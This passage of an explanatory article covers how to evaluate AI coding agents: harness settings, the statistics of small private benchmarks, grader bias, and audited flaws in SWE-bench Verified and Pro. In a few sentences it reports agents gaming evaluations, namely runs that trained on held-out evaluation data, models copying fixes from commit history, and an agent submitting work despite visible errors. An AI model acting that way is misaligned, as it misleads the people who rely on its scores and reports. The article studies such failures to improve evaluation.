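A later change probably matters more for clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on three paid plans from 14 August. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's documentation from June, auto mode also encourages Claude to carry on instead of pausing to ask the user for clarification, unless the prompt explicitly depends on such questions. An engineer who updated Claude Code but never changed its settings might then see fewer questions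 from the same model.

Fixing the version number may not be enough to make runs repeatable, because Claude Code also downloads feature flags, which are switches that Anthropic can change remotely. In November, Anthropic (2026) added an option that stops the downloads and leaves every switch at its built-in value. This makes runs easier to repeat, but the agent may then behave differently from the one the engineer uses every day.

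For each result, the owner of a private benchmark should therefore record:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort
- the harness version, permission mode and feature-flag setting
- the full text of her instructions, including files the harness reads automatically
- the tools available, including any time limit on questions
- any memory or earlier conversations the agent can see.

The time limit is easy to miss because Claude Code reads it only from the user's personal settings. Copying the benchmark's project folder to another computer won't copy the limit. After an update, the user can rerun a model she has already tested. If its score changes, the model is probably not the cause.

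### Four agents with and without coaching

Trinh and colleagues first ran HiL-Bench in a research harness called SWE-agent. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues repeated it in *HiL-Dynamics* with agents closer to those engineers use: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1. They tested each agent as supplied, and again with a custom tool for reaching a human and detailed guidance on when and how to ask. OpenCode had no question tool of its own, so it had the custom one in both tests.

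The agents rarely asked questions in their default setup. Some harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code. All four agents improved with coaching. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7% to 53% for Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code. The agents used the custom tool much more effectively than their built-in ones.

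Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording. Telling the agents that they must ask or fail, and banning them from inferring answers from the code, raised Codex's average from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7 and produced its 53% result. With the same wording, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions, and its result was 12%. For Claude Code, the ban mattered more. The original guidance let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code, and Claude Code often did so. Removing this permission raised its success rate by 22% in relative terms. In Willison's interview, Wu says Anthropic teaches Claude to make good assumptions when a request is vague, which may be part of the reason.

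In SWE-agent, GPT models asked questions early, while Claude models read more of the project first. But GPT-5.5 explored more at the start when it ran in Codex, so the harness partly explains why it asked early in SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 also checked its work far less in SWE-agent, while in Codex it often ran into visible errors and submitted the work anyway. The GPT-5.5 results are the best evidence of the harness's influence here, because the other comparisons between products also involve different models.

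Codex improved a lot, but the benchmark favored the coaching. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, and the answers are deliberately left out of the code, so always asking and never inferring is a good strategy. In the invoice task, the same instruction would make an agent ask about the file format, which it could have found in the project. The experiment included no tasks without gaps, so it couldn't measure how often the coached agents would ask unnecessary questions. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents ask reasonable questions but still fail to recognize when to ask. Even the best coached agents missed many gaps.

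### A separate agent to look for gaps

Another approach uses one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. *Curiosity by Design*, an early version of this approach from July 2025, trained one model to decide whether a request was clear and another to write a question if it was not. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built a multi-agent system that estimates whether information is missing separately from writing the code. They tested it on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands. The system resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent.

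A higher resolve rate could come from more questions, better ones, or the additional agents' work on the problem. Edwards and Schuster do report that the system asked less on simple issues and more on complex ones, which is one sign of better judgement. The method did less well in *CONTRA*, a rival group's October 2026 study of short exercises, described earlier. It often missed necessary questions, and the study's own method scored higher with all four models. Edwards and Schuster's system may need a real project to investigate before its estimates are useful, since the short exercises provide only the request.

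### Training a model to write questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model only to write questions. The model reads an incomplete bug report and asks all its questions at once, before a separate agent starts coding. GPT-5 simulates the user and answers from the complete report.

The researchers first estimated which kinds of missing information do the most harm. They removed different details from SWE-bench Verified issues and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of detail contributed to success. Information about the error, such as a crash message, had the largest estimated contribution, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish the full ranking.

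The small model, Qwen3 8B, learned from 3,000 example sets of questions and then practised on 1,000 more issues. During practice, another model graded each set in four steps:

1. **Is the answer already in the report?** The score is the share of questions that ask for something new.
2. **Are the questions specific?** The score falls if questions resemble one another or would suit any bug report.
3. **Can the user answer?** The score is the share of questions whose answers are in the complete report. "Share the stack trace" would normally pass, while a question about the internal order of operations would not.
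4. **Does the answer matter?** Each question gets the weight of its category, and the score is the average. Error information has a weight of 0.34 and expected behaviour 0.105.

A set that scores too low at one step gets no reward and goes no further. Otherwise, the reward is the average of the four scores:

reward = (new + specific + answerable + relevant) / 4

Checking for redundant questions first prevents the model from scoring well on the third step by asking for information it already has, because the complete report always contains the answer to a redundant question. If one of four questions is redundant, the first score is 3/4.

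The table shows results on 250 issues. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that the answers restored.

| Who wrote the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue | Share the user could answer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% | 69% |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% | 75% |
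| Nobody, complete report | 41.6% | 0 | – | – |

The trained model led GPT-5 by only three issues, so they were about equally good. But the trained model asked 41% fewer questions and so received fewer answers, roughly 1.1 per issue compared with 1.9. This is the clearest evidence that training can improve the choice of questions. About 26% of the trained model's questions concerned error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, while GPT-5 asked about the spacing commands inside an intermediate file, which few users would understand.

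Removing the fourth step from the reward lowered the success rate to 32.0%, and removing the third lowered it to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take the second result as proof that unanswerable questions do active harm. That seems too strong, because 24.4% is still slightly above the success rate with no questions, and GPT-5 nano did better with an equally low share of answerable questions. The paper's table and text also disagree about which detail is missing most often. The table lists error information as missing from 65% of unclear issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text reverses the two. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful detail and the one people most often leave out, which weakens the paper's argument that frequency is a poor guide to importance.

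The weights come from bug reports, so they may not suit other work. Both critical gaps in the invoice export concern expected behaviour, which this reward gives little weight. The reward also has no term for coverage, so one excellent question can score as high as three, even if two critical gaps remain open.

### Learning from earlier conversations

An agent that remembers a user's previous answers may not need to ask again. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, test this with the CAPA benchmark. In one of their examples, a user always uses "normalize" to mean the same one of two statistical methods. The benchmark has 600 simulated conversations about HumanEval exercises, in which each user keeps leaving out the same kinds of information. The model sees five finished conversations with a user, then gets a new unclear request from that user.

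Across 12 models, this history raised the share of exercises solved in the first reply by an average of 15.6 percentage points. Success within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points, so the history mainly helped models solve exercises sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 60.3% in its first reply with the history, compared with 24.3% without it.

However, much of the improvement did not depend on the history coming from the same user. The researchers also gave three models conversations with other users. They then tested the right user's history with an added step, in which a model first determines whether the history settles the new request and identifies the most useful conversation. The table gives the share of exercises solved in the first reply.

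| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history | Same user's history, checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost as much from strangers' conversations as from the right user's. It may have learned from them what these exercises usually require, or just that it should write code sooner. GLM-5.2's results are better evidence of learning about a particular person, since it gained 12 points more from the right user's conversations than from strangers'.

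Xu and colleagues measure how often a model can do without questions, but not whether it asks better ones when it needs to. Their simulated users are also unusually consistent. A real engineer might want payment dates in an accountant's export and issue dates in a sales report, and an agent that relied on the earlier answer instead of asking again would get the sales report wrong. Memory can also spoil a private benchmark. If the agent's memory carries over from the first run of the invoice task, it will already contain the detail about dollars in the second, so the benchmark's author has to clear it between runs.

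## How much can a small private benchmark show?

Even if an engineer clears the agent's memory and keeps every setting the same, a second run of her benchmark will often give a different score. With only a few dozen tasks, chance alone can produce a gap that looks like a real difference between two models. In 2026, the health-care technology company Fullscript published results that help estimate how big a gap has to be to suggest a real difference.

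### Thirty-six tasks from one codebase

Fullscript wanted to choose a coding agent for work on its service that interprets patients' laboratory results. It classified six months of its engineers' code changes and built 36 tasks with a similar mix, giving extra weight to risky work. Of these, 23 require writing code and 13 require other work, such as a code review or a design plan. Some of the code tasks are routine. Others contain a subtle trap, such as a service-wide rule that a plausible change would break.

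The agent receives a brief and the project's usual instructions, while the grader has the reference solution, the hidden tests and a list of expected findings. Fullscript accepted a code task only if its hidden tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference solution. Each attempt gets a pass or fail and a score out of 100 for how much of the work an engineer could keep. A breach of clinical safety sets that score to zero, even if the tests pass.

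Each agent attempted each task once. The table gives Fullscript's counts for three separate comparisons, with a 95% interval calculated from each count.

| Comparison | Agent | Tasks solved, out of 36 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models as normally used | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 45–75% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 42–73% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 30–60% |
| Models from several vendors, without add-on skills | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 56–84% |
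| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 50–80% |
| | GLM-5 | 20 | 40–70% |
| | Qwen3 Coder Next | 15 | 27–58% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 25–55% |
| Claude Sonnet in two harnesses | pi | 22 | 45–75% |
| | Claude Code | 18 | 34–66% |

The intervals treat the 36 tasks as a sample from a much larger supply of similar work. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate. For a success rate p on n tasks, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

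(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is more common but works badly on small benchmarks. If an agent passes all 10 tasks, the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or a Bayesian method for a single model's pass rate.

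Even the Wilson intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because they assume the tasks are independent. Fullscript's tasks belong to eight families, and an agent that misunderstands the safety rules may fail several tasks in that family. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one published reading test.

The measures of clarifying questions have the same problem. If an agent asks about 10 of the 20 critical gaps in a ten-task benchmark, its coverage is 50%, with an interval of about 30% to 70%. The needless-question rate of 20% in the earlier example (6 of 30 control runs) has an interval of about 10% to 37%. If those 30 runs were three attempts at each of ten tasks, the real uncertainty is larger.

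### Comparing agents on the same tasks

The wide intervals make it hard to compare two agents by their totals alone. A paired comparison is more sensitive because it compares their results task by task. Tasks that both agents pass or both fail give no reason to prefer either one.

Fullscript reports that the two harnesses got the same verdict on 30 of the 36 tasks. Since pi solved four more tasks in total, it must have won five of the other six and lost one. If the harnesses were equally good, each of those six results would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, is:

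p = 2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22

If one harness wins five of six disagreements, an exact sign test shows that a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time by chance, well above the usual threshold of 5%. With six disagreements, the result would fall below that threshold only if one harness won them all.

In the same data, pi led by 11 percentage points. The standard error of that difference would be about 12 points if the harnesses had attempted different sets of tasks. It is 6.6 because both attempted the same tasks and tended to do badly on the same ones. The 95% interval still runs from about 2 points in favour of Claude Code to 24 points in favour of pi, and the method used to calculate it tends to make intervals too narrow with so few tasks.

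The more tasks the agents disagree on, the bigger the lead has to be:

| Tasks with different verdicts | Smallest split with p below 0.05 | Lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 8 |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 9 |
| 18 | 14 to 4 | 10 |

Sonnet's six-task lead over Haiku in the first comparison would therefore pass the test only if Haiku solved no task that Sonnet failed. The same is true of Opus's six-task lead over GLM-5 in the second, although Fullscript writes that Anthropic's best models "lead clearly".

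Results for a single family of tasks are even weaker evidence. Sonnet passed all five code-review tasks and Qwen3 Coder Next passed none, but even that difference gives p ≈ 0.06. Fullscript also compared several models across eight families, so there were many opportunities for a striking result to appear by chance.

### Running the same agent again

Sonnet solved 22, 24 and 18 tasks in Fullscript's three comparisons. The setup changed each time, so chance may not explain all of the variation, but Fullscript also saw individual tasks switch between pass and fail from one round to the next. Sonnet beat Opus by one task in the first comparison and lost by two in the second.

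Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of variation with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They ran each combination of model, harness and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) ten times on all 500 tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

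Small differences early in a run can change whether a model solves the task. In one pair of runs, a model's reasoning about a change to the Django web framework was identical for 93 tokens. It then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

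A typical standard deviation in the study was 1.5 percentage points. If Fullscript's agents varied as much on each task, the standard deviation on 36 tasks would be about 5.6 points, or two tasks. About one time in five, two runs of the same agent would then differ by at least four tasks, which is the gap between pi and Claude Code.

Fullscript also tested two packs of skills, which are extra instructions and tools for an agent, on the 23 code tasks. The largest gain was from 15 tasks to 17. Fullscript says ten of twelve setups matched or beat their baseline, but only nine of the twelve used skills. In its table, eight of those nine matched or beat their baseline. With one attempt per task, these gains are too small to show that the skills helped.

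Repeating the runs can make an apparent lead disappear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a tool that makes benchmark tasks from a project's accepted code changes. On five tasks, one configuration led the baseline by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it led by 0.300 on a single task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three times, the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. The difference on the single task vanished because it had come from one unusually bad run by the baseline.

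Jarmak averaged the three runs for each task before comparing the configurations. Three attempts at one task provide less evidence about an agent's general ability than one attempt at each of three tasks, so an engineer who treats 36 tasks with three runs each as 108 independent results will get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### What 36 tasks can detect

Before running anything, an engineer can estimate the smallest gap her benchmark is likely to detect. A formula from Miller, simplified here for two agents that vary equally from run to run, gives:

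smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √((ω² + 2σ²/K) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of times each agent attempts each task. The variance σ² measures how much an agent's result on one task varies from run to run. The variance ω² measures how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists.

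Miller's example assumes that each agent's true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, which gives σ² = 1/6, and that the two agents' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Miller reports ω² as 1/9, but the correct value under these assumptions is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. The table uses 1/12 and gives the smallest detectable gap in percentage points.

| Number of tasks | One run per task | Three runs | Ten runs |
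|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 39 | 30 |
| 36 | 30 | 21 | 16 |
| 100 | 18 | 12 | 10 |

The row for ten tasks is especially rough because the formula uses an approximation that suits larger samples. A benchmark of 36 tasks, each run once, can reliably detect a gap of about 30 percentage points, or 11 tasks. Two harnesses with the same model will usually get the same result on more tasks than the example assumes, so a somewhat smaller gap would be detectable.

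Adding new tasks helps more than repeating runs. Detecting a 30-point gap takes 100 attempts per agent with ten tasks run ten times each, but only 36 attempts with 36 tasks run once each. However, an engineer has to spend time writing each new task, while a repeated run requires only computing time and money.

Repeated runs help more if she cares only about these 36 tasks, not about similar work in general. With the variation estimated above, five runs of each agent would be enough to detect a 10-point gap, and about 20 would be enough to detect a 5-point gap.

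A single task can need even more repetition. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Results from the same combination varied more than the six averages did, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each combination to detect the differences between agents reliably.

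Two agents may differ in quality even when a benchmark detects no difference. Fullscript concluded that Sonnet and Opus were tied on quality and chose Sonnet because it cost less than half as much. The choice is reasonable, but the real quality gap could still be 20 points in either direction.

### Tasks that everyone passes

All three Claude models solved every Fullscript task on recommendation logic. Those tasks made the benchmark resemble the company's real work, but they did not help rank the models. Most of the differences in score came from the harder task families. For example, Sonnet solved six of the eight tasks on safety rules, while Haiku solved three.

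As models improve, fewer tasks distinguish between them. In September 2026, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported results for 21 tasks in the Ruby on Rails web framework, with three runs of each. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed 58 of 63 runs, and Claude Fable 5 passed 57. There was one task that neither leader solved. The leaders still differed in cost, at $75 for Fable 5.1 and $120 for Opus 5. Kryukov and Petrov are preparing larger tasks because this set leaves little room for higher scores.

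Adding harder tasks restores some of the separation between agents' scores, but it also makes the set less like ordinary work. An engineer can report results for routine and hard tasks separately, using the routine tasks to judge whether an agent is good enough for everyday use and the hard ones to see where agents differ.

### Collecting one model's failures

Saving only tasks that a model has failed, as ezyang does, biases the benchmark against that model, and the effect can be large.

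Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail 20 of the same 100 tasks, with 10 failures in common. If the engineer uses A every day and saves the 20 tasks it fails as her benchmark, A scores 0 out of 20. B scores 10 out of 20 because it fails only the 10 shared tasks.

| Tasks in the benchmark | A solves | B solves |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 80 | 80 |
| A's 20 failures | 0 | 10 |
| The 30 tasks that either model failed | 10 | 10 |

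More tasks of the same kind wouldn't help. With 200 of A's failures, B would score about 100 and A would still score 0, so the engineer would be even more confident in the wrong conclusion. Collecting the failures of both models removes the bias in this example, but a third model might still have an unfair advantage because none of its own failures are in the set.

Some of A's failures will also have been bad luck. If A normally solves one of those tasks half the time, it may well pass on a second attempt. The engineer should run A again under the same conditions as B, instead of giving it a zero for its original failures. Otherwise almost any new model will look like an improvement.

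The bias can extend to related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined language tests from which researchers had removed the examples that were easy for a chosen model. The remaining examples could be unfairly hard for other models built from the same pretrained model. On two tests, the strongest filtering also left all the models' scores between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change the ranking. If coding models behave similarly, a collection of tasks that one Claude model failed may be unfair to the next Claude model too.

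### Bias in the grading

An engineer who grades the work herself usually knows which model produced it. If she expects one model to be careful, she may excuse an odd choice as deliberate but treat the same choice by another model as a mistake. She can reduce this bias by removing the models' names, shuffling the attempts and grading all the attempts at one task together. Some bias will remain because some models have a recognisable style. Regrading a few attempts a week later would show how consistent she is.

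An LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. Fullscript used an Anthropic model to judge free-text answers, and warns that this may have favoured the Claude models. Hidden tests decide whether the 23 code tasks pass, so any bias should mostly affect the other 13 tasks, which include the code reviews where Sonnet beat Qwen by five to none. Pi's wins over Claude Code were also concentrated in planning and review, but favouritism towards a vendor is unlikely to explain them because both harnesses used the same model in that comparison.

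An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same solution. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the programmer Dan Luu examined Senior SWE-Bench, a published benchmark that uses an LLM judge to help decide whether a solution is "tasteful". He had an agent regrade the same solutions, written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ten times. The new verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half for both models, though neither judge is necessarily right.

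In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, for instance by training on the labelled file meant only for evaluation. Those runs included the seven highest scores, so a grader who looked only at the scores would have chosen a rule-breaking program as the best.

### Old tasks and leaked prompts

A private benchmark gradually stops representing its owner's work. Fullscript took its mix of tasks from six months of changes and plans to repeat this periodically. But if it replaces every task at once, it won't be able to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or easier tasks. It can avoid this by keeping some old tasks and running at least one old model on the new ones, if the vendor still offers it.

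The tasks may also become less private. Each time an engineer tests a model that runs on a vendor's servers, she sends the vendor her request and any code the agent reads. Whether the vendor may keep this material or train on it depends on her contract and settings. The hidden tests and the gap list can stay on her own computer unless she gives them to a hosted LLM judge or simulated user, which would send out the answers too. She can save a few tasks for important decisions, or use a judge that runs on her own machine.

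If she suspects that a model has trained on one of her tasks, she can write close variants and check whether the model does unusually well on the original compared with the variants.

### The pelican test

The best-known use of this method is Castillo's check on Willison's pelican test, which asks a model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written as code. Willison (2025) had argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a company that trained on his prompt would get caught, because its model's drawings of other animals on other vehicles would be noticeably worse.

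In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) used seven models, each from a different company. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the overall scene in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. These rankings alone don't rule out special training, since pelicans and bicycles may just be hard to draw. Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for the difficulty of each combination and check whether any company's model did better than the others on pelicans, bicycles or the two together.

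Only one of the 21 estimates passed the usual 5% threshold. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 0.27 points better on bicycles than expected (p = 0.022). With 21 tests, chance alone should produce about one such result. GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage on the exact combination, at 0.35 points, but this was also within the range of chance (p = 0.12).

All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle face right, but this may not be a sign of memorisation, because 81% of all the bicycle drawings and 78% of all the pelican drawings also face right. Antelopes and pelicans on scooters face right in 20 of 21 drawings.

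The study makes a large effect of training on this one prompt unlikely, but it could easily miss a small one. The intervals extended about 0.6 points on either side of the estimates, on a scale that spans only four points. The regression also compares each company with the average, so it would miss an advantage that all seven had gained equally. And, as Castillo points out, a company that trained its model on SVG drawings in general would improve its drawings of every combination.

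The judge came from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models it scored. This matters less than it did for Fullscript, because a bias towards Terra's style would raise the scores of all its drawings, and Castillo was looking for an advantage on only some of them. An engineer can use the same design to compare an agent's results with and without answers to its questions. If the judge favours an agent equally in both conditions, the difference between the agent's two scores stays the same.

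### Choosing a tool for oneself

The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, is sceptical of casual trials. Many people test a new model with a few favourite trick questions, but strong models sometimes fail these for no obvious reason. Drawings are hard to rank once they are all fairly good. For example, it isn't clear whether a pelican with its feet on a bicycle's pedals is better than one whose bicycle has spokes in its wheels. General impressions may contain some information, but Goedecke thinks people can easily fool themselves. He recalls that opinion of GPT-5 was very negative at its launch, and that he took months to recognise how good it was at agentic coding.

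Goedecke doesn't trust formal benchmarks much either, because real problems need a lot of context, any set of tasks covers only a small part of programming, and AI companies have strong reasons to do well on public tests. Instead, he gives a model the problem he is already working on and compares its work with his. This is slow, because he has to understand the problem well enough to judge the answer.

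A private benchmark like Fullscript's avoids some of these objections because its tasks come with their real codebase and AI companies have little reason to train for them. A private benchmark also makes Goedecke's method easier to repeat. He could save the problems on which he had compared a model's work with his own and give them to the next model.

Defenders of personal benchmarks also say that the aim is to choose a tool, not to establish which model is best for everyone. On Hacker News, the user pants2 argued that the best benchmark is one built for your own use, and was surprised by the results after finally building one. Luu makes a similar point about DeepSWE, a published benchmark of 113 tasks on which GPT-5.5 scored well above Claude Opus 4.8. He looked through the task names and found almost nothing like his own work, so the overall score did not help him choose a model.

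This is a good but limited reply. Someone choosing a tool has to pick one, and she doesn't need as much proof as a published claim does. Suppose she is choosing between pi and Claude Code using only Fullscript's 5-to-1 split. If she starts with no opinion about how such splits usually turn out, a simple Bayesian calculation gives a 94% chance that pi is better on tasks like these. If she starts with the equivalent of 18 earlier disagreements split evenly, the chance falls to 79%. Either way, she should lean towards pi, which also cost about a third less, unless she cares more about speed. A wrong choice would do little harm because she can switch back.

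A developer who builds a benchmark only to choose her own tool can still bias the results. If she includes only tasks that her current model failed, or grades models she likes more generously, the benchmark can lead her to the wrong tool for her own work.

An engineer may not always need to choose between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that three runs were too few to rank the agents, but that keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. An engineer with good tests could do the same with whichever agent she already has.

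The argument from personal choice also no longer applies when a whole team relies on the results. In *Shadow Evals*, Pan describes three engineers who each say their latest change improved quality, citing different numbers from their own private sets of tasks. Each may be right about their own tasks, but nobody can tell whether the product got better. Pan's rule is that if a result influences a decision to accept a change, another engineer must be able to reproduce it on a different machine using only the team's repository.

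## Are published benchmarks more reliable than private ones?

Pan's rule lets one team check its own results. If a benchmark's owner also publishes the tasks and graders, outsiders can look for faults, repeat the runs and test models that the owner never tried. A published benchmark usually has far more tasks than one engineer could write. Its owner may also be able to pay people to do or review the same work, which provides a human baseline for the agents' scores. Because every AI company can run the same tasks, readers can compare models from different companies.

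Some research requires this openness. Bjarnason and colleagues, for instance, needed a public benchmark for their 60,000 attempts. But published tasks can still be flawed. In 2026, close inspection revealed serious faults in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks.

### Flawed tasks and remembered answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced developers reviewed each one. The developers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

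In 75 of the 82 flawed tasks, the hidden tests checked something that was not in the request. The tests required particular implementation details in 49 tasks (35.5% of all audited tasks) and checked extra functionality in another 26 (18.8%).

One task was to add type hints to the diagrams that a tool generates from Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. Another task came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The request describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Even an agent that could ask questions would have little reason to ask about the other two.

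The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more. An agent that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure real progress. With 500 tasks, the margin of error from chance is only about 3 points either way for such a score, but a larger sample doesn't correct faulty tests.

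GPT-5.2 still passed the faulty tests for 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the request did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the request for some tasks. On an unclear task, such recall can be mistaken for good judgement, as it may have been with Qwen 3 Coder.

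Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, once judged the error rate in SWE-bench Verified to be relatively low. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its entry *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The recommended replacement

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July, after the audit in its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Codex agents then investigated each flagged task with access to the project, which helped them separate real gaps in the specification from those that nearby code would settle. After a researcher reviewed the agents' findings, OpenAI counted 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) as broken. A parallel review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, identified 249 (34.1%).

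OpenAI describes four main faults. Some tests require details that the request doesn't specify. Some requests omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. Other tests are so weak that incomplete work passes, and some requests mislead the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the request specified one space and the hidden test required two.

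For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the fault the reviewing engineers chose most often. The other three faults together account for about 25% of tasks, so unstated requirements were the main problem in at most a quarter of them.

Publishing SWE-bench Pro let outsiders find its faults but did not oblige anyone to fix them. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, another auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks and urged people not to adopt it. The most common fault in that sample was weak tests. One request said that users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. In another task, the tests required a bug, because a check for "is not one of" had to return false for a value that was not on the list. A reader who later audited the whole set reported the faults to the project and, by their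 own account, got no reply.

Models can also cheat on published benchmarks. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history. It substituted DeepSWE, which Luu had found so unlike his own work. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. A buyer who relied on the index would have changed her mind because of this one substitution, though the new order isn't necessarily right, since DeepSWE has different tasks.

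Faulty tests do not always change a benchmark's ranking. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of work. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the description did not state and the agent could not infer. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. Removing the affected tests left the overall ranking much the same but shifted scores within individual projects.

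Ding also checked four other benchmarks. The problem affected a third or more of the tasks where the specifications were release notes or LLM summaries, but almost none where the authors had written or screened the tasks to suit the tests. Engineers commonly build private benchmarks by having a model summarise an old code change, then grading agents with the tests from that change. These results show that this method often produces unfair tasks.

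Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* makes the same argument about company backlogs. Engineers write tickets for colleagues who know the background, write tests for one particular change, and never audit either for use in a benchmark. Faros AI therefore says that a benchmark built from a backlog will have a larger share of faulty tasks than SWE-bench Pro. That is plausible, but the company gives no measurement, and it sells a service that grades replayed work without running tests.

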